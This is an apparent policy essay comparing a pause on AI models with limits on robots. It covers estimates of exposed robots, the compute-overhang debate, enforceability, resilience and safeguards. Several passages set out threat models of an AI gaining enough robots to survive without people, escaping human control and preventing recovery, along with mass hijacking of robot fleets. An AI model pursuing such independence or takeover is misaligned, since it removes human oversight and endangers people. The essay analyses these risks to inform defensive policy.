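Together, these limits make a long campaign by hijacked robots look implausible at present. They do much less to prevent a short attack by many robots at once. Robot makers are also working to remove two of the limits, because customers want longer battery life and more capable robots.

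### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple multiplication shows how a pause in model development could change the number of robots open to attack:

exposed robots = robots in use × share with a weakness that an attacker can exploit

Suppose the world has 150,000 general-purpose robots when the pause begins, and the number doubles every year. After five years there are 4.8 million. If a fifth of them have an exploitable weakness throughout, the number exposed rises from 30,000 to 960,000. If better security cuts that share to 1% by the fifth year, 48,000 are exposed.

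| | Robots in use | Exposed at 20% | Exposed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 150,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| Five years later, doubling every year | 4.8 million | 960,000 | 48,000 |
| Five years later, doubling every two years | 850,000 | 170,000 | 8,500 |

These numbers are illustrative, but the starting stock and growth rate are not far from some forecasts. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* quotes an estimate that companies will ship nearly 60,000 humanoids in 2026, and Bank of America expects 90,000. If the stock stood at 150,000 at the end of 2026, doubling it every year would mean adding 1.2 million robots in 2030, the same number Bank of America forecasts for that year. The firm quoted by TechRepublic expects about 500,000 a year by then. If shipments grew steadily at the rate its figures imply, the stock would reach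 about 2 million by the end of 2031, less than half of the 4.8 million in the example.

The number of exposed robots depends more on the share with a weakness than on the growth rate. Lengthening the doubling time from one year to two cuts the final number by a factor of nearly six, while cutting the share from 20% to 1% reduces it by a factor of 20. The share is also much harder to predict. If the stock had the same mix of brands as recent shipments, a flaw in every AgiBot robot would expose 43% of it, or about 2 million robots. Yearly doubling is hard to offset even with very good security, because the share would have to fall to about 0.6% to keep the number of exposed robots at its starting level of 30,000.

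The average share of vulnerable robots can also hide the worst case. If 1% of the 4.8 million robots have a weakness, an attacker can control 48,000 of them. If there is instead a 1% chance that every robot has the same weakness, the expected number is still 48,000, but the attacker could control all 4.8 million. A regulator worried about catastrophe should therefore care most about the largest number of robots that one flaw could expose.

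The outcome depends most on the assumption that the exploitable share would stay at 1% after the pause. A weakness is exploitable only if an attacker can find it, so the share depends on how good the attackers are. Pausing would help because attackers would have roughly the same models while security teams fixed the flaws those models could find. But a stronger model might later find flaws that had been in the robots all along, and the share could jump back to 20%.

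### The overhang argument

The idea that a pause could make things worse comes from a debate about chips. Suppose governments banned more capable AI for five years while chip makers kept improving their products. If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, a developer could buy four times as much for the same money when the ban ended. This unused computing power, called an overhang, might let the next models improve in one sudden jump, which would leave less time to find problems than steady progress would.

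Robots could accumulate in the same way. The online supplement *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* says that the longer AI takes to become smart, the more robots there will be for it to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares do not recommend limiting robots instead, because they think a superintelligent AI might not need any.

#### A search for past overhangs

If overhangs were common, the history of technology should contain some. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no clear example. He was looking for cases where something external, such as a law or a war, stopped progress in a technology while its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up quickly.

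The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and during the war engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but never quite reached the old trend. Few people cared enough about the record to spend much money on it, so a more important technology might have caught up sooner and more smoothly.

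Other bans didn't lead to a jump. Americans drank less just after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Nuclear power was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Its advocates now hope that lighter rules could cut construction costs tenfold, whereas a full overhang would imply a cut of about a millionfold.

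AI Impacts suggests several explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. For example, American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and the guidelines that replaced the ban were stricter than the rules before it. Investors and skilled people also leave a banned field and may not come back. And if a ban removes much of the demand for an input, that input improves more slowly.

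#### How far the finding transfers to robots

The last explanation fits chips fairly well, because AI developers buy so many of them, but it fits robots badly, because factories, hospitals and households could keep buying robots for the work they already do under a models-first policy. AI Impacts allows for this exception when the paused technology is only a small part of the market for its input, as fast cars were of the market for jet engines. Investors might also move money from the paused models to robots, which would make robots spread faster.

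A robot overhang would also take effect much faster than the jet engines did. Someone had to design a new car around the engine, whereas the owner of a robot might connect it to a better model within a day. It could take longer if the model first needs better control software, as GPT-6 Astra did before it could use a pair of robot arms efficiently. Older robots might also have worn-out joints or clumsy hands that no model could fix.

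More importantly, Heninger was looking for sudden jumps in performance, while the worry about robots requires only that there be more of them in five years than there are now. His findings are good evidence that models wouldn't leap ahead after a pause, but they provide little evidence about how many robots would be available to those models.

#### Sooner or just more suddenly

A harm that needs both a dangerous model and a certain number of robots becomes possible when the later of the two arrives. If enough robots are already waiting for the model, adding more doesn't make the harm possible any sooner.

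Suppose a dangerous model could exist now but would need 20 million robots to survive without people. If there are 150,000 robots now and the number doubles every year, it will reach 20 million in about seven years. If a pause delayed the model by five years, the model would arrive when there were 4.8 million robots, and it would still be able to survive without people in about year seven. A harm that needed a million robots would become possible after five years instead of a little under three. A harm that needed no robots would be delayed by the full five years.

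On these assumptions, a pause shortens the warning but never makes the danger arrive sooner. People would have two years, instead of seven, to study the model while it had too few robots to survive alone. That is a real loss if studying the model itself is the best way to make it safe, as many opponents of a pause believe. It matters less if researchers could use the five years of the pause to make progress with weaker models.

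The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't affect how fast robots multiply. A very capable model would probably speed up robot design and manufacture, so without a pause the 20 million robots might exist well before year seven. The overhang argument is therefore a weak argument against pausing at all, and works best against ending the pause carelessly, with companies connecting a powerful new model to millions of machines in the same week.

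### Four policies compared

A government could limit models first, robots first, both or neither. A robots-first policy here means limiting the number or abilities of general-purpose robots while models keep improving.

| | Models first | Robots first | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty catastrophe | Less help for attackers from new models; hijacked robots remain a danger | Fewer robots to hijack; attacks through networks and people remain | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
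| Loss of human control | Delays it | Little effect | Delays it | No delay |
| Human extinction | Delays a dangerous model, but more robots may await it | Keeps an AI dependent on people for longer | Longest delay | Least delay |
| Benefits forgone | Faster research; better software for robots | Cheaper building and care; less dangerous work for people | Most of these | None at first |
| Enforceability | Few developers to watch; no control over copies already downloaded | Easy to check new designs, hard to check owners | Hardest | Nothing to enforce |
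| Reversibility | Robots are slow to withdraw | Nobody can recall a published model | Keeps most options open | Keeps fewest options open |

Restricting models first reduces the risk of catastrophe and loss of control more than restricting robots first, because robots are only one of several routes to either. For extinction, the comparison changes over time. While robots are rare and clumsy, those limitations protect people without any policy, so restricting robots adds almost no protection. It would add much more once robots could do most of the work of running power stations and chip factories.

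#### How hard it is to hold models back

Critics doubt that anyone can enforce a limit on models for long. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare enforcing such a limit to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which took an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even that was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no similarly scarce ingredient for AI, since the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months.

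They expect a government determined to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands to demand more and more control. It would have to restrict downloadable models, then paid access to models that companies run on their own computers, and perhaps what researchers may publish. A society that relied on these restrictions would be badly prepared if a cheaper training method suddenly made them useless.

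The comparison slightly understates what limits on training can do, because the largest training runs depend on scarce chips and data centres that are easy to spot. That gives governments some control over the next generation of models, but not over models as capable as today's best, which anyone may be able to download within months. Restricting models first could plausibly delay abilities that don't exist yet, but it couldn't protect robots from attackers who use the models of 2026.

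Limits on robots are hard to enforce because robots end up in millions of places and their owners can alter them. But an inspector can take a robot apart, and unlike a model, it can't be copied over the internet.

#### How hard it is to take robots back

The models-first policy looks weakest on robots, because their spread is hard to reverse. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down or changing a fleet may require someone to visit warehouses, hospitals and people's homes one at a time. A permanent network connection would let the maker do this remotely, but it would also give attackers a way in and raise privacy concerns.

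Once machines do most of the physical work in an industry, companies also redesign workplaces around them, as they already have in some warehouses and ports. Workers lose the practical skill to do the job or even supervise it. Alt and colleagues compare the result to cities that developed around cars for decades, a pattern that planners now struggle to reverse.

Robots wear out, so a government could in theory stop new sales and wait for the old machines to fail. If they lasted five years and their ages were evenly spread, half would be gone in two and a half years. But by then hospitals might have no one left who could do the lifting. A training limit is much easier to reverse, since the government only has to repeal it. Under a models-first policy, the government can therefore still change its rules on models later, but it gradually loses the ability to restrict robots.

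Adding a limit on robots would keep both options open, but it would give up most of the benefits of both technologies and require governments to enforce two difficult rules at once. The policy of no special limits avoids these drawbacks at first, but it relies on finding and repairing damage quickly, a defence that all four policies tend to neglect.

### Preparing for failure

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do. They want many kinds of defence, not just safer models. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it has to become central. They also announce STABL, a non-profit that will study how to improve resilience.

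Resilience is the ability of a system to withstand harm and recover from it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use computer security as their main example. When worms spread across the internet and caused billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their operating systems and got better at sending out fixes. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Tools that find software flaws much faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have generally made better use of them than attackers.

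Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this went badly for a while, when teenagers could knock major websites offline. They also expect AI attacks to endanger schools, hospitals and power grids now, because these have had little help with security. They still think such help would cost far less than strict control of models and would work wherever an attack comes from.

Governments plausibly neglect resilience because improving it requires legislatures to approve funding, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and local councils to do dull work. Restricting AI companies requires only a few high-level decisions and puts the burden on the firms that created the problem.

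Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when keeping things as they are becomes a goal in itself. One of their examples is resistance to self-driving cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers. They would therefore support the part of the models-first policy that lets robots spread, but be sceptical of the part that restricts models.

How much resilience helps depends on how severe the harm is. A city can recover from a day of hijacked delivery robots if it has prepared for one. If a society loses control of its AI, the AI may prevent it from recovering, and recovery from extinction is impossible. A society also can't build resilience by learning from earlier failures if the first failure is the worst one. Resilience is therefore a good response to the exposed robots in the example above, but a poor substitute for limits on models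 that could take over permanently.

### What a models-first policy would need

The policy, as usually described, relies on ordinary robot safety rules, which mainly guard against accidents. It would need additions to deal with attackers and the end of the pause.

The most urgent measure is safety equipment that works even when the software is wrong or hostile. Barez proposes a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. These would protect people from a model's mistakes, from hackers and from future models that nobody has tested. Some of RAND's design options, such as allowing updates only by wire and including a safe way to shut down, would help in the same way.

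Makers could also send out updates in stages. If an update went to 1% of robots and then paused for a few days, a faulty or malicious one would at first reach only 48,000 of the 4.8 million robots in the example. Staging wouldn't stop an attacker who bypassed the maker's update system, so regulators would still have to work out how many robots any single flaw could expose. To do that, they would need to know which robots are in use and what software they run.

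Governments would need to plan how the pause would end before it began. They could treat releasing a new core model and connecting it to robots as separate decisions. A developer might first offer the model for office work, then connect it to a thousand robots in supervised workplaces, and only later to everyone's robots. This would restore some of the warning time that the pause takes away. It would work only if robots were built to reject commands from models not yet approved to control them, because otherwise any owner with an internet connection could connect a robot to the new model early.

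Today's models would stay in use throughout, so the policy would also have to include better protection for networks and industrial equipment, and screening of DNA orders. Hospitals and warehouses could practise working without their robots for a day, as they already do for fires. They would lose some output, but enough people would stay trained that switching the robots off would be a realistic choice.

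Finally, a government could let robots into homes, farms and warehouses but require people to keep doing some of the essential work in power stations and chip factories, because those jobs make an AI dependent on people. The rule would cost little in 2026, when robots can't do most of that work. It would become more expensive as robots improved, and companies would press governments to drop it.
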